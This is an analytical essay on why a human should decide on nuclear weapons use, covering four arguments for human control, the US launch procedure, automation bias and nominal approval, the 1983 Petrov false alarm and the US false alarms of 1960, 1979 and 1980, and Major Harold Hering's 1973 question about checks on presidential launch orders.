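# Why a human should decide on nuclear use: four reasons and what each requires

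## Four reasons for a human decider

Nuclear command and control is the set of arrangements through which a state's leaders learn of an attack, decide whether to use nuclear weapons, and get the order to the crews who fire them. The people, procedures, sensors and communication links involved are called nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3. Computers have been part of it since the Cold War, and the spread of artificial intelligence (AI) through armed forces has raised the question of how much more of the work machines should do. At least four of the nine nuclear-armed states, the United States, the United Kingdom, France and China, have said that humans must keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons, but governments seldom say why.

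People who explain why a human should decide tend to give several reasons at once. In an opinion piece for Stars and Stripes, a newspaper for the American military, Rob Maness, a retired US Air Force colonel who commanded a nuclear mission wing, gave four reasons for keeping AI out of the president's nuclear decision. He wrote that an AI system might misread satellite imagery and recommend a strike when nobody was attacking, whereas the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov disbelieved a faulty warning of American missiles in 1983. He also argued that the president must bear the "moral weight" of using the weapons, and that the president's sole authority to order their use keeps the military under civilian oversight. Finally, he wrote that President Kennedy's restraint in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 drew on human qualities, including empathy, that Maness thinks a machine lacks.

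The four reasons are separate arguments. A machine that read satellite images better than any analyst would answer the first but not the other three. Petrov's case supports the first but not the third, since he had no authority to order a launch. Maness asks that the president's briefcase of nuclear plans stay in human hands, but Petrov worked at a warning post, and a rule about the briefcase would not keep a human there. Maness even recommends "improved intelligence fusion", the combining of data from many sensors, which is one of the jobs for which armed forces most want AI.

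### What each reason claims

The error-catching reason is that a person is needed to notice and stop false warnings and faulty advice. It depends on human involvement leading to fewer mistaken launches, so evidence could defeat it. The philosopher Jovana Davidovic made this point about conventional weapons in *What's Wrong with Wanting a "Human in the Loop"?* (2022). Some systems, such as a ship's automatic defences, have to respond faster than a person can and may work better when no one has to approve each shot. In such cases, it would be hard to justify requiring a person for the sake of safety.

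According to the responsibility reason, a person must weigh the killing beforehand and answer for it afterward. On this view, it matters that a human decides, whatever the result. Even a machine with an excellent record could leave a responsibility gap, meaning a harm caused through a machine for which nobody can fairly be held responsible. A leader who signs whatever a screen recommends may be legally answerable without having weighed the killing. In a large nuclear war, weighing it beforehand probably matters more than answering for it afterward, because there may be no court left to hear the case.

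The legitimacy reason also concerns who decides. It holds that only someone with political authority may decide for a people. That authority does not depend on wisdom, so the decision belongs to an elected president even if a colonel would choose more wisely. In *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*, Bruce Blair (2018) wanted much tighter limits on what an American president could order, but he still listed civilian control among the virtues of the existing procedure and wrote that nobody should ever compromise it.

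The restraint reason is the claim that people can refuse nuclear use out of horror, fear or moral conviction, and that this capacity must remain part of the decision. Like the error-catching reason, it justifies a human decider by results, but it covers cases where a person refuses even though the warning is true and the order valid. The security scholar Herbert Lin wrote in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) that people without a genuine fear of nuclear war are probably not the best people to decide on it. Kenneth Payne, who studies strategy, repeats in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) his earlier argument that AI systems lack the bodily, emotional basis of human judgment about war, "for better and for worse". The qualification is fair, since fear can also lead to a panicked launch.

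Some strategists will not see the capacity to refuse as a strength. Payne cites experiments by Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz suggesting that nuclear threats backed by automated systems may be more credible because they reduce human control. If deterrence depends on the enemy's belief that retaliation will come, a person who might not retaliate weakens it. The restraint reason can also conflict with legitimacy. An officer who refuses a valid order from an elected leader may save many lives, but he also puts his own judgment above that of the person the public chose.

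### From first warning to launch

The American procedure is the best documented. It allows the least time in the case planners fear most, a large missile attack with little notice. According to the Congressional Research Service, a missile from Russia would reach the United States in about 30 minutes, and one from a submarine nearer the coast might take half as long. A president who wanted to launch before the warheads landed would have to complete every step in that time.

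Machines do nearly all the work in the first stage, when satellites detect the heat of a launch and ground radars track the missiles in flight. These sensors belong to an NC3 architecture of perhaps 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025).

People enter at the second stage, assessment. Software collates the signals, and staff treat an attack as a real possibility only when two kinds of sensor that work on different physical principles, such as radar and infrared, both indicate one. *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019), a study that Congress required, describes two further checks. Human analysts ask whether an attack makes sense given the international situation, and participants in a conference then compare independent sources.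 The study reports that staff recognised every past false missile warning as false before it became a matter for a presidential decision.

The 1979 case among those false warnings gives some idea of what the analysts contribute. A training tape had ended up in a live American warning computer. Lin argues that an AI system integrating all the sensor data would almost certainly have mistaken the tape for a real attack, because a realistic training tape supplies the same data as a real attack. Only someone who could look beyond the sensor data had a chance of catching the mistake.

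If the warning stands, the third stage is consultation. The president joins an emergency conference with the defence secretary, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff (the senior military adviser) and other commanders. The head of Strategic Command, which runs US nuclear forces, explains the options. A military aide who is always nearby carries the "football", a satchel of prepared war plans. Blair wrote that in some high-threat situations the briefing may last only 30 seconds, and the president may then have six minutes or less to decide. He also reported that in exercises and real incidents over the previous decade, the call often failed to reach key advisers in time, and sometimes none of them joined. Those who do join may advise and object, but the president has sole authority, meaning he can order nuclear use without anyone else's consent.

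The order next goes down a human chain. As Lin points out, no leader in any known system literally presses a button that fires the missiles. In the United States, the president proves his identity with a code from a card nicknamed the "biscuit". The Pentagon's war room then turns the chosen option into a short coded message and sends it directly to the crews, which takes a couple of minutes. According to David Wright's *Trump and the Nuclear Codes*, the message contains the launch plan (with its targets and number of warheads), the time of launch, and codes that the crews compare with codes in their own safes.

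Execution is the last and quickest stage. Crews of land-based missiles need about a minute. Wright says submarine crews need 12 minutes, and Blair says the first submarine missiles leave about 15 minutes after the president gives the order. Blair thought a cancelling order from Strategic Command would almost certainly arrive too late.

Blair's shortest figures add up to roughly ten minutes from the start of the briefing to the launch of the land-based missiles. That leaves about 20 minutes to detect an attack from Russian territory, assess it and find the president, or about five minutes if the attack comes from a submarine close to the coast.

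Chambers and colleagues think this picture of a headlong sequence is misleading. In their account, officials would go back and forth between assessing the situation and working out options, and a launch is a possible outcome but not the presumed one. The president can always wait. Many plausible crises would allow hours or days, and American submarines at sea would survive a first strike and could answer later. Blair replies, in effect, that practice differs from doctrine. He quotes General Lee Butler, a former head of the strategic forces, who described a system "structured to drive the president invariably toward a decision to launch under attack". Officers call this pressure "jamming" the president, and a president under it has the right to wait but very little help in doing so. Chambers and colleagues report that staff had recently made the scripts for these conferences "more conversational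 and less interrogative", which is some evidence that the older scripts put heavy pressure on the president.

Every stage uses conventional software, but where AI is used is partly guesswork. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025), Jack Shanahan, a retired lieutenant general, found no evidence that any nuclear state intended to build AI directly into its NC3 systems or formal decision procedures. He thought AI would almost certainly enter indirectly, through intelligence, surveillance and conventional command systems whose output reaches the same leaders, and he warned that the leaders might not know it. The head of Strategic Command has said that he will use AI "to enable and accelerate human decision-making" and keep a human in the loop.

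The Pentagon's plan for a joint command network provides one route for AI into NC3. The plan has three parts, "sense", "make sense" and "act", and AI is central to the second. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), one of the plan's five lines of effort is to integrate NC3 into the network. AI is therefore most likely to enter at the assessment stage, where the analysts work.

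Davidovic (2026), in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, explains why this matters for people later in the process. She writes about the use of AI agents on the conventional battlefield. An agent combines a large language model (an AI system trained on text that produces answers and plans in words) with tools and a memory. It would decide which sensor to consult next and how to reconcile conflicting readings. If a drone shows four vehicles and a patrol reports "a small convoy", the agent decides what the discrepancy means, and the commander sees its conclusion. Davidovic concedes that it is unclear how far armed forces have adopted such agents. Her argument applies to any system that interprets evidence before a person sees it, because a person who sees only the final picture has little left to judge.

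### In the loop, on the loop, and nominal approval

With a human in the loop, a system cannot act until a person takes a required step. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person supervises and can intervene. Robert Sparrow and Adam Henschke draw this distinction in *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs*, a paper on teams of soldiers and machines. With the human out of the loop, the system runs without further human involvement once someone has activated it. The same weapon can switch between these arrangements. Aegis, a naval defence system that Davidovic discusses, has four levels of autonomy, and the commander can choose a different one for each kind of threat.

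Phrases like "in the loop" describe a person's position relative to one action, so they are less reassuring than they seem. A president can be in the loop for the launch while nobody is in the loop for the assessment that prompted it. Lin complains that official commitments leave the extent of "the loop" unclear. It certainly includes the decision to launch, but whether it includes reading early-warning data or drafting recommendations remains in dispute.

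He then describes the worst case that would still pass as having a human in the loop. A fully automated chain begins with satellite and radar data and ends with a high-confidence recommendation on the leader's screen. The leader says yes, knowing only what the machine has supplied. This is nominal approval, a formal "yes" given without the time, information or practical freedom to say no. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over one's own judgment or other evidence, makes nominal approval more likely.

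This can happen without anyone intending it, and Davidovic's 2022 essay describes how ordinary, conscientious testing can lead to it. Engineers test a targeting system with trained operators and find that the operators distrust it in certain situations, for instance when the target is next to something that looks like a school bus. The system was right, so the engineers remove the distracting detail from the display, and the operators then agree with the system more often. Accuracy improves, but the operators now agree partly because the designers adjusted the display until they did. Davidovic calls this "pretend human control". Human approval can also be nominal without AI. Blair describes the response to an apparent attack as close to the rote performance of a script, and a president with six minutes to decide may have no more practical freedom than Lin's leader at the screen.

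*Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) lists four conditions that system designers must meet for human approval to be real. Staff must be able to reject the machine's output without breaking the workflow, and to see which model, data and rules produced it. Ambiguous or grave cases must go automatically to a higher level of review. The output must never set off an attack by itself. Lin's automated chain meets only the last condition, so it would satisfy anyone whose only worry was a machine that launches by itself.

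### Three roles for the person in control

In the debate about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention, the legal scholar Daniele Amoroso and the philosopher Guglielmo Tamburrini have done the most useful work on what the human is for. Diplomats had broadly agreed that weapons should stay under human control but could not agree on what that control consisted of. Amoroso and Tamburrini worked out what it should consist of from the arguments for having it, and arrived at three roles for the human.

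As a fail-safe actor, the human prevents a malfunctioning weapon from hitting civilians. The argument assumes that people make different mistakes from machines, not that they make fewer overall. In tests, image-recognition systems have mistaken school buses for ostriches and turtles for rifles, which no soldier would do. A person might therefore catch an error the machine was about to make, even if the machine made fewer mistakes on average.

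As an accountability attractor, the human makes it possible for a court to convict someone. War crimes require intent or knowledge. If a weapon behaves in a way that its commander could not have foreseen, the commander, the programmers and the manufacturer all have a defence, and the court may be unable to convict anyone.

As a moral agency enactor, the human ensures that a being capable of moral judgment makes the decision over someone's life. On this view, respect for the person in the line of fire requires this even when the target is lawful.

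The fail-safe actor is the same as the error-catching reason. The accountability attractor covers the half of the responsibility reason that concerns accountability after the act. The moral agency enactor covers the other half, weighing the decision, and loosely matches the restraint reason. Amoroso and Tamburrini want a moral agent involved out of respect for the victim, whereas the restraint reason is that a moral agent may refuse. The two are still connected, since an agent who could not refuse would not be exercising moral judgment.

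The three roles leave out legitimacy. That is reasonable on a battlefield, where the political decision to fight has already been made and it makes little moral difference which trained officer confirms a target. But a nuclear launch may itself be the decision to go to war, and it may commit an entire population to retaliation. A lieutenant in a launch centre could catch errors, answer in court and feel the full horror of the act, but would still have no right to make that decision for the country.

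### Four questions

Whether a human presence serves any of these reasons depends on who the person is, when in the process they act, what they know, and what power they have to refuse, none of which the phrase "human in the loop" specifies.

In the American chain, the answers differ for the analyst, the president and the launch crew. The analyst at the warning stage has the best chance of catching a false alarm but no say over what the president does. The president has the authority but comes in after others have assessed the warning, and when time is short knows only what a 30-second briefing can convey. The launch crew can physically refuse by not launching, but they act last, have about a minute's work to do, and can learn from matching codes only that the order is authentic.

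## The Soviet false alarm of 1983: people as a check on error

In September 1983, Stanislav Petrov, a 44-year-old lieutenant colonel, was the analyst in charge of the night shift at Serpukhov-15, a secret Soviet bunker south of Moscow where a computer searched satellite data for American missile launches. His job was to judge whether a warning was genuine and report it to his superiors. He did not control any missiles. The details of that night support a narrower claim than the one advocates of human control over nuclear decisions often make, that he saved the world.

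### The night of 26 September

The satellites were new. Soviet ground radars could detect warheads only after they rose above the horizon, which left the leadership 15 minutes at most. The Soviet Union hoped the satellites would double that time (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000, *False alarm, nuclear danger*). Relations with the United States were bad. Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner that month, and NATO was preparing an exercise, Able Archer, that would simulate the run-up to a nuclear attack.

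Shortly after midnight a siren went off and a red screen lit up with the word "launch". The computer rated the reliability of the alert as "highest", as Petrov recalled in the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013). A minute later the siren sounded again for a second missile, then for a third, fourth and fifth, and the screen changed to "missile strike". Petrov's instructions required him to base his decision on the computer readouts. He had a direct line to the top commanders, but for a few seconds he could not move.

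He had several reasons for doubt that the computer lacked. His training had taught him that an American first strike would be enormous, and he thought nobody would start a war with five missiles. Another group of operators who monitored American missile forces had detected nothing, and neither had the ground radars. The strength of the alert also made him suspicious, because a signal had to pass 28 or 29 checks before the computer accepted it, and he was not sure a real one could have passed them all in those conditions.

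Petrov phoned the duty officer at army headquarters and reported a system malfunction. He put the odds that the alarm was false at 50-50, and he knew he was right only 23 minutes later, when nothing had exploded. Forden and colleagues write instead that he "took no action" and that the General Staff seems to have been calling him for information. Petrov's report of a malfunction is better supported, since he described making it in two interviews. A few days later his superiors reprimanded him for mistakes in the logbook.

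The most likely cause of the alarm is sunlight. When the siren sounded, the satellite on watch, the missile field at Malmstrom in Montana and the sun were in a straight line. Soviet engineers had chosen a shallow viewing angle so that the atmosphere would absorb stray light from the ground. Forden and colleagues suggest that high clouds, above most of the atmosphere, reflected sunlight to the satellite, and that the missile count rose as one cloud after another did so. They call the cloud explanation a guess, but it fits with a change the Soviet Union apparently made the next year, when it began watching the same fields from a second angle with a satellite in a different orbit.

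Some of Petrov's reasons for doubting the alarm were stronger than others. The lack of radar confirmation was weak evidence, because a missile launched from Montana a few minutes earlier would still have been below the radars' horizon. The small number of missiles was much stronger evidence, but it was partly luck. Forden, in *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*, points out that the same reflections might have produced hundreds of apparent launches, and then Petrov's training would have led him to believe the screen. It was also luck that Petrov was on duty. He said he was the only one on his team with a civilian education, and that his colleagues, all career soldiers, would have raised the alarm.

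Petrov's own account concerns only whether the computer was right. In a film about him, his character speaks of not wanting to start a nuclear war. But Petrov said in the Los Angeles Times' *Russian who ‘saved the world’ recalls his decision as 50/50* (2015) that he had no time for such thoughts and had to decide how reliable the information was. He is therefore a good example for the error-catching reason but a poor one for the restraint reason. The Soviet officer on the submarine B-59 who opposed firing a nuclear torpedo in 1962 is a better example of restraint.

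### How much depended on him

In the popular version, a report from Petrov would have led to a Soviet launch. The BBC describes retaliation as the Soviet protocol, and Petrov believed that nobody above him would have questioned his report. Horowitz (2026) writes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that nuclear war could easily have resulted if Petrov had trusted the machine.

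Two specialists on Russian nuclear forces think the false alarm alone would not have led to a launch. Vladimir Dvorkin, a retired general, told the Associated Press that the leadership would have waited for radars to confirm the attack before launching. Pavel Podvig, one of the three who explained the alarm by sunlight, goes further. *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon* (Korducki, 2025) quotes him as saying that "Nobody would've launched anything based on that information." In his account, the alert went up the chain automatically, whatever Petrov did, through the air defence forces and the General Staff to the national leadership. On a warning alone, he says, the leaders would at most have issued a preliminary command, which made it possible to transmit a launch order. They would not have given the order itself until there were nuclear explosions on Soviet soil.

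Podvig's account is more convincing than the popular one because it describes the steps between a warning and a launch. But it assumes that frightened leaders would have followed procedure, which nobody can verify, and Forden thinks a warning of hundreds of missiles might have led to a mistaken launch. The research institute Chatham House takes a position between the two accounts, crediting Petrov with calming a situation that could have led to the preliminary command. This mattered because a state that prepares its forces for launch during a false alarm removes one of its own safeguards.

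If Podvig is right, the case supports having several levels of checking more than relying on one officer with good instincts. Each level above Petrov had its own chance to check the warning against other sources.

### The American alarms of 1960, 1979 and 1980

On 5 October 1960 a new radar in Greenland warned of a Soviet missile attack, reportedly with 99.9% certainty. It had picked up echoes from the moon rising over Norway. Staff at the station worked this out before anyone told the president, according to the political scientist Nathan Orlando, as reported by the Russian-language news outlet RTVI. Few details are available about who noticed what. The original mistake was presumably human, because the radar's designers had not allowed for echoes from the moon.

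On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), which ran the American warning system, showed a massive Soviet strike. So did screens at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles. At least ten fighters took off, as did the president's airborne command post, without the president on board. Within minutes, officers checked the raw satellite data, called the radar sites and found no sign of an attack. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* adds that relations with Moscow were calm enough for some officers to be sceptical from the start.

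People both caused and caught this false alarm. NORAD was testing its computers with software that simulated an attack, and the simulation somehow got into the live display. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls the usual story, that a technician loaded the wrong tape, a distortion. NORAD's commander later admitted that his staff could not reproduce the failure.

Herbert Lin argues that an AI system would almost certainly have taken the tape in the 1979 alarm for a real attack. That would be true of a system that got its data from the contaminated computer. But the satellites and radars showed no attack, and the officers caught the mistake by checking them. An AI system connected directly to those sensors could have done the same.

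The alarms of 1980 came from a fault in a small computer that converted NORAD's warning data into messages for the other command posts. The messages should have contained a row of zeros when no missiles were in flight, but the computer began to replace some of the zeros with 2s. On 3 June the screens at Strategic Air Command showed 2 missiles, then 200, then 2,020. Within two minutes the command had ordered bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines, a precaution it took even when it knew the data were ambiguous. A display at the Pentagon showed 220 missiles, all supposedly landed already.

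NORAD's own screens showed no attack because their data arrived by another route. In the US Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained to President Carter how the duty officers had recognised the fault. Their boards showed any sensor readings next to the computer's output, and because there were no readings, the officers suspected a false alarm from the start. It still took 33 minutes to stand the bombers down. Engineers then installed an automatic check to block the false data, but it failed three days later when the same fault returned, and the bomber crews started their engines again. This time NORAD immediately declared that it had no confidence in the displays.

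The cause was probably a 46-cent chip, though NORAD could not make the suspect part fail again in tests. Human mistakes also contributed. The Pentagon blamed the design of the messages as well as the chip, and Congress's auditor, the GAO (1985), listed lax test procedures alongside the chip in its review of the false warnings of those years. The GAO said that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions".

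One of these alarms reached the White House staff. In a memoir quoted by the National Security Archive, Robert Gates, later defence secretary, describes a 3 a.m. call to Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski. A military aide, William Odom, reported about 250 missiles. Brzezinski asked for confirmation, and Odom called back to report 2,200. Brzezinski was convinced that the United States had to hit back. A minute before Brzezinski meant to ring the president, Odom called again to say that the other warning systems showed no launches. The National Security Archive dates the call to November 1979, and Kimball (2019) to 3 June 1980. Kimball's date seems more likely, since Forden puts the 1979 alarm shortly before nine in the morning. Either way, Brzezinski, the most senior person involved, asked for confirmation but did not catch the error himself, which came to light through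 data from the other warning systems.

Brown concluded that the "human safeguards" had worked well and that the country must keep relying on them. The political scientist Scott Sagan thinks this conclusion is too comfortable. He argues that officials blamed a cheap chip or a stray tape to avoid examining how the organisation produced errors. He also argues that the same alarms could have gone much worse in a crisis, or if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at the time.

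### What a second check is worth

How far to believe an alarm depends on how rare real attacks are. The figures that follow are invented for illustration. Suppose a real attack comes on one day in a million. A sensor detects 99% of real attacks and gives a false alarm on one day in ten thousand. Over a million days, nearly three thousand years, it will produce about 100 false alarms and, most likely, one true one. When it sounds, the chance of a real attack is therefore only about 1%. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the same result:

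(0.99 × 0.000001) ÷ (0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.0001 × 0.999999) ≈ 0.0098

If a second sensor has the same error rates and its errors are independent of the first's, both will give a false alarm on the same day only once in 100 million days, and both will sound in 98% of real attacks. When both sound, the chance of a real attack is about 99%.

Suppose a reviewer replaces the second sensor and agrees with whatever the first sensor's screen shows. The alarm now nominally has two confirmations, but the chance of a real attack is still 1%.

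The second sensor is valuable because it is independent, meaning that whatever causes a false alarm in the first does not also cause one in the second. The arithmetic is the same whether the independent check is a person or a machine. Even a small overlap in causes makes the second sensor much less useful. If one false alarm in ten has a cause that affects both sensors, then when both sound the chance of a real attack is about 9%, not 99%.

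The arithmetic also supports Sagan's worry about crises. If leaders have reason to put the chance of an attack that day at one in a thousand, a single alarm from the same sensor implies a 91% chance that an attack is under way. Leaders in a crisis would therefore have good reason to believe an alarm that they would rightly doubt in a quiet week. If they had overestimated the danger, a false alarm would seem to prove them right.

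This reasoning is the basis for the American rule that two kinds of sensor must confirm an attack, which engineers call "dual phenomenology" (Depp and Scharre, 2024, *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability*). Two satellites of the same design might well make the same mistake at the same time, but a different kind of sensor probably would not. Sunlight on a cloud can look like a rocket's exhaust to an infrared satellite but will not show up on radar as a warhead in flight. The moon returns a radar echo but does not look like a rocket launch to an infrared satellite.

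The rule also worked when the doubtful signal came from radar. In January 1995 Russian radar crews saw a Norwegian research rocket whose path resembled that of a missile launched from an American submarine, and President Boris Yeltsin activated his nuclear briefcase for the first time. Forden is fairly confident that Russia's satellites, which still covered the American missile fields around the clock, showed no launches there.

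But waiting for a second kind of sensor to confirm a warning takes time. By the late 1960s American radars gave about 15 minutes' warning of a missile from the Soviet Union, and the satellites then nearing deployment were expected to give 25 to 30. A president who insists on radar confirmation uses up about half of the warning time. Bruce Blair thought that such safeguards had weakened after planners adopted the option of launching under attack in the late 1970s.

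The rule also covers only the sensors. In 1979 and 1980 the false data entered between the sensors and the screens, and the rule helped only because officers could ask what the sensors had actually detected. *Defensive Watch*, a 1985 article in Air & Space Forces Magazine, describes NORAD's command director contacting sensor sites around the world as soon as a launch appears. This contact makes the human check independent, and designers could remove it without anyone noticing, by giving the director a better summary.

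### When the person only repeats the machine

Automation bias leads a reviewer who should judge independently to agree with the screen, like the reviewer in the example. In 2003, American Patriot air defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft during the invasion of Iraq. Depp and Scharre note that humans were in the loop both times but did not fully understand the system they were supposed to control. Kania (2018), in *The Critical Human Element in the Machine Age of Warfare*, compares these cases with Petrov's. She blames the shootings on naive trust in the system and poor preparation. She suspects that an officer today might be less willing than Petrov was to doubt a computer, because people have grown used to relying on algorithms in everyday life.

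A later experiment suggests that how much people know about AI affects how readily they trust it. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, some with advice from a human analyst or an AI system. Those with the least experience of AI tended slightly to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among the most knowledgeable. This is consistent with Petrov's case, since he was a technical specialist who knew the satellites were new and unproven. But the participants were members of the public with nothing at stake, so the experiment cannot show what a trained officer would do during an alarm.

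Training is important because of this result and because the job is hard. Depp and Scharre doubt that anyone can watch a machine for hours, spot the one moment when it is wrong, and take over correctly. The wording on the screen also matters. If an algorithm detects that a crew is fuelling a missile, the display could read "fueling" or "preparing to launch". An analyst who sees "fueling" may look for more information, but "preparing to launch" already includes a conclusion about what the crew intends.

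### Dismissing a real attack

So far the argument has covered only false alarms, but a check that stops them can also stop true alarms. In the example, requiring two sensors to agree roughly doubles the share of real attacks the planners miss, from 1% to 2%.

Nobody knows how often people would make this mistake, because no real nuclear attack has ever tested them. This is a serious weakness in the historical case for human judgment. In the example, an officer who dismissed every alarm from the first sensor without looking would be right 99 times in 100, and he would have been right about every false alarm of the Cold War. Petrov's doubts were reasonable, but his being right does not show whether officers like him judge well or are just reluctant to believe that a nuclear attack has begun.

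In 1980 Brown told Carter that he was determined not to let repeated false alarms lead people to ignore a real one. Marshall Shulman, a State Department adviser, had complained a few months earlier of "complacency" in handling false alarms.

The harm from wrongly dismissing a warning depends on which nuclear forces survive the attack. If its president wrongly doubted a warning, a country with submarines at sea would lose its land-based missiles but could still retaliate. A launch on a false warning would kill millions when no attack was under way, and nobody could call it back. It therefore makes sense for such a country to accept some extra risk of dismissing a real attack. The balance is different for a state with a small arsenal that one strike might destroy. Horowitz argues that states' confidence in their ability to strike back will largely determine how dangerously they use AI in their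 nuclear forces, since less confident states will be under more pressure to speed everything up.

Overriding a computer can also put an officer at personal risk. By the BBC's account, Petrov breached his instructions by not reporting the computer's false warning as an attack. In the Lieber Institute's *Reentering the Loop*, the lawyers Eric Talbot Jensen and Carolyn Sharp argue that states should penalise people who wrongly override an autonomous weapon, unless the circumstances justified it. They also observe that people already hesitate to override machines for fear of being wrong. The exception for justified mistakes would have to be generous, or the penalty would increase that hesitation.

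### Could machines check better?

Orlando defended human judgment in a 2026 article in the journal *Survival*, which RTVI summarises and quotes at length. Building on the classic deterrence writers Bernard Brodie and Thomas Schelling, he argues that deterrence depends on time, communication and the chance to think again, all of which involve people. He cites the false alarms as evidence that people have prevented disaster by departing from instructions out of common sense. He thinks AI systems cope badly with anything outside the routine and do not understand causes well enough to act sensibly in a new situation. He would let them analyse data and make equipment more reliable, but not decide on a launch.

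Orlando's use of Petrov is the weakest part of his argument. He says that Petrov's superiors would almost certainly have ordered a launch, which Podvig and Dvorkin both deny. His point about new situations is better. The alarms of 1960 and 1983 came from reflections that the designers had not provided for, and software could filter these out only after engineers knew about them. But this argument depends on what AI systems can do now, and it would be weaker if they improved. Orlando also overlooks that Petrov's best argument was simple enough for a programmer to have written it as a rule that treats a five-missile attack as suspicious.

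Software could help with several of the errors described here. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) lists software that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to judge whether it is a missile. Northrop Grumman was developing this software for the US Space Force in 2024. Other programs could compare a suspected launch with the heat signatures of past ones, or look for odd sensor readings that point to a broken part. This last kind might well have caught the faulty computer of 1980, although the automatic check engineers installed at the time did not.

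Early warning is hard for machine learning, however, because algorithms learn from examples and, as Horowitz points out, there are no large collections of real nuclear attacks. Engineers would have to use simulated ones, so the algorithm would not learn about anything the simulations left out. Depp and Scharre ask whether the United States should require two AI systems with different algorithms and different training data to agree. That would protect against a flaw in one of the algorithms, but the second system would also need its own sensor. If both used data from the same satellite, the same sunlight could fool them.

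The more promising argument is that if software recognises a launch sooner, leaders have longer to think, which Horowitz suggests could reduce the pressure for a hasty launch. The extra minutes allow an independent check if leaders spend them waiting for the radars, but not if planners use them to fit in more attack options. The question may not be urgent in Washington. Scharre and Depp (2026) say in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that AI in nuclear operations is "taking a back seat" at the Pentagon for now, behind planning and intelligence work.

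Catching errors is therefore a reason to place people at the warning and assessment stages, where they can still compare sources, but it is little reason to have someone merely sign off at the end. The reason holds only as long as people add something the machines lack. If independent sensors and well-tested software one day produced fewer false alarms and missed fewer attacks than people do, a human reviewer would add delay and new mistakes, and this reason would favour removing the reviewer.

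## Major Hering's question of 1973: moral responsibility

In 1973 Harold Hering, a major in the US Air Force, was learning to launch Minuteman missiles from underground control centres. He had spent most of his career in the Air Rescue Service, and in Vietnam he had flown helicopters into enemy fire to pick up downed pilots. A few weeks into the course, at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California, he asked an instructor about the president's part in a launch. The Air Force never answered him, and he lost his career because he kept asking.

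Hering's question is usually shortened, as in Bunk's *What if the President Ordering a Nuclear Attack isn’t Sane?*, to how he could know that a launch order "came from a sane president". The instructor had told him to put the question in writing, and Hering read from that letter in Radiolab's radio documentary *Nukes* (2017). He wrote that he might one day have to launch because of an "invalid, unlawful order", and he asked how he could be sure that he was taking part in a justifiable act. He would turn his key if the order came, but with "a conflict of conscience". Nobody had told him what checks applied to the president, so he would have to put "blind faith" in one man, whose health, personality and politics might affect the order. The letter raises a broader question than the famous version, since a sane president can order an unjustifiable attack.

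A classroom discussion of a pre-emptive strike, in which the United States would fire first, worried Hering. The crew's only evidence that the attack was necessary would be the order itself. He had no complaint about the checks on the crews, which his instructors explained in detail. Two officers decode each order and compare results, and both must turn their keys at the same moment. But he found "a complete void" at the level where the order begins.

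### The Air Force's answer

About six days before graduation, the Air Force took Hering off the course. His superiors told him to have more faith in the country's leaders. They also said he had no "need to know", the military rule that limits secret information to people whose jobs require it. Hering replied that he did have a need to know, "because I am a human being", the journalist Ron Rosenbaum reports in *An Unsung Hero of the Nuclear Age* (Slate, 2011). A military judge offered to tear up the question and forget the matter, but Hering still wanted an answer.

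Hering asked for a transfer if the Air Force would not answer his question. The Air Force withheld his promotion to lieutenant colonel, ended his flight pay and took away his top-secret clearance. It also permanently disqualified him from the programme that certifies people as reliable enough to handle nuclear weapons. In January 1975 a board of inquiry recommended his discharge on the ground that he had failed to show acceptable qualities of leadership. Rosenbaum writes that he was discharged, but Hering says the Air Force ordered him to retire after he had exhausted his appeals. He became a long-haul truck driver and later a counsellor for the Salvation Army.

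The public record mostly gives Hering's side. *The President and the Bomb, Part III*, by the historian Alex Wellerstein (2017), uses Hering's journal and a magazine article attached to congressional hearings of 1976. Wellerstein was still trying to get the Air Force's files when the documentary aired. The best statement of the Air Force's case comes from General Russell Dougherty, who headed Strategic Air Command. He wrote that Hering had repeatedly said he would turn his key, but always on a condition of his own, such as believing the order was legal or being convinced that the launch was a moral necessity. Hering told Radiolab that this was false. He said he had assumed there was a check on the president and only wanted someone to confirm it.

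The two men were arguing about who should weigh the killing before a launch. In Dougherty's version, Hering wanted to weigh each order himself before obeying it. In Hering's version, he wanted to know that someone above him was required to weigh it. Neither version is about accountability, which means that a court, a legislature or the public can make someone answer for the deaths afterward. A state can have accountability even if nobody weighed the killing beforehand, since it could still punish a general who launched without thinking.

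The Air Force did not want its crews to do the weighing. Its published doctrine of 2015, which Wellerstein quotes, holds that using nuclear weapons "will always be a political decision and not a military one". Bruce Blair, who was already a launch officer while Hering was in training, told Radiolab that his own training had conditioned him "almost like a Pavlovian dog". Another former trainee, Steve Jonak, recalled in *They did what* (2011), published in the high school newspaper The Kirkwood Call, that trainees watched classified films of what the weapons do in the first days of the course. They then received a form on which to pledge that they would launch on a valid order from the president. If Jonak remembers correctly, the Air Force asked trainees to face the killing only once, for all future orders together, when they could not know the target, the reason for the attack or the number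 of people it would kill.

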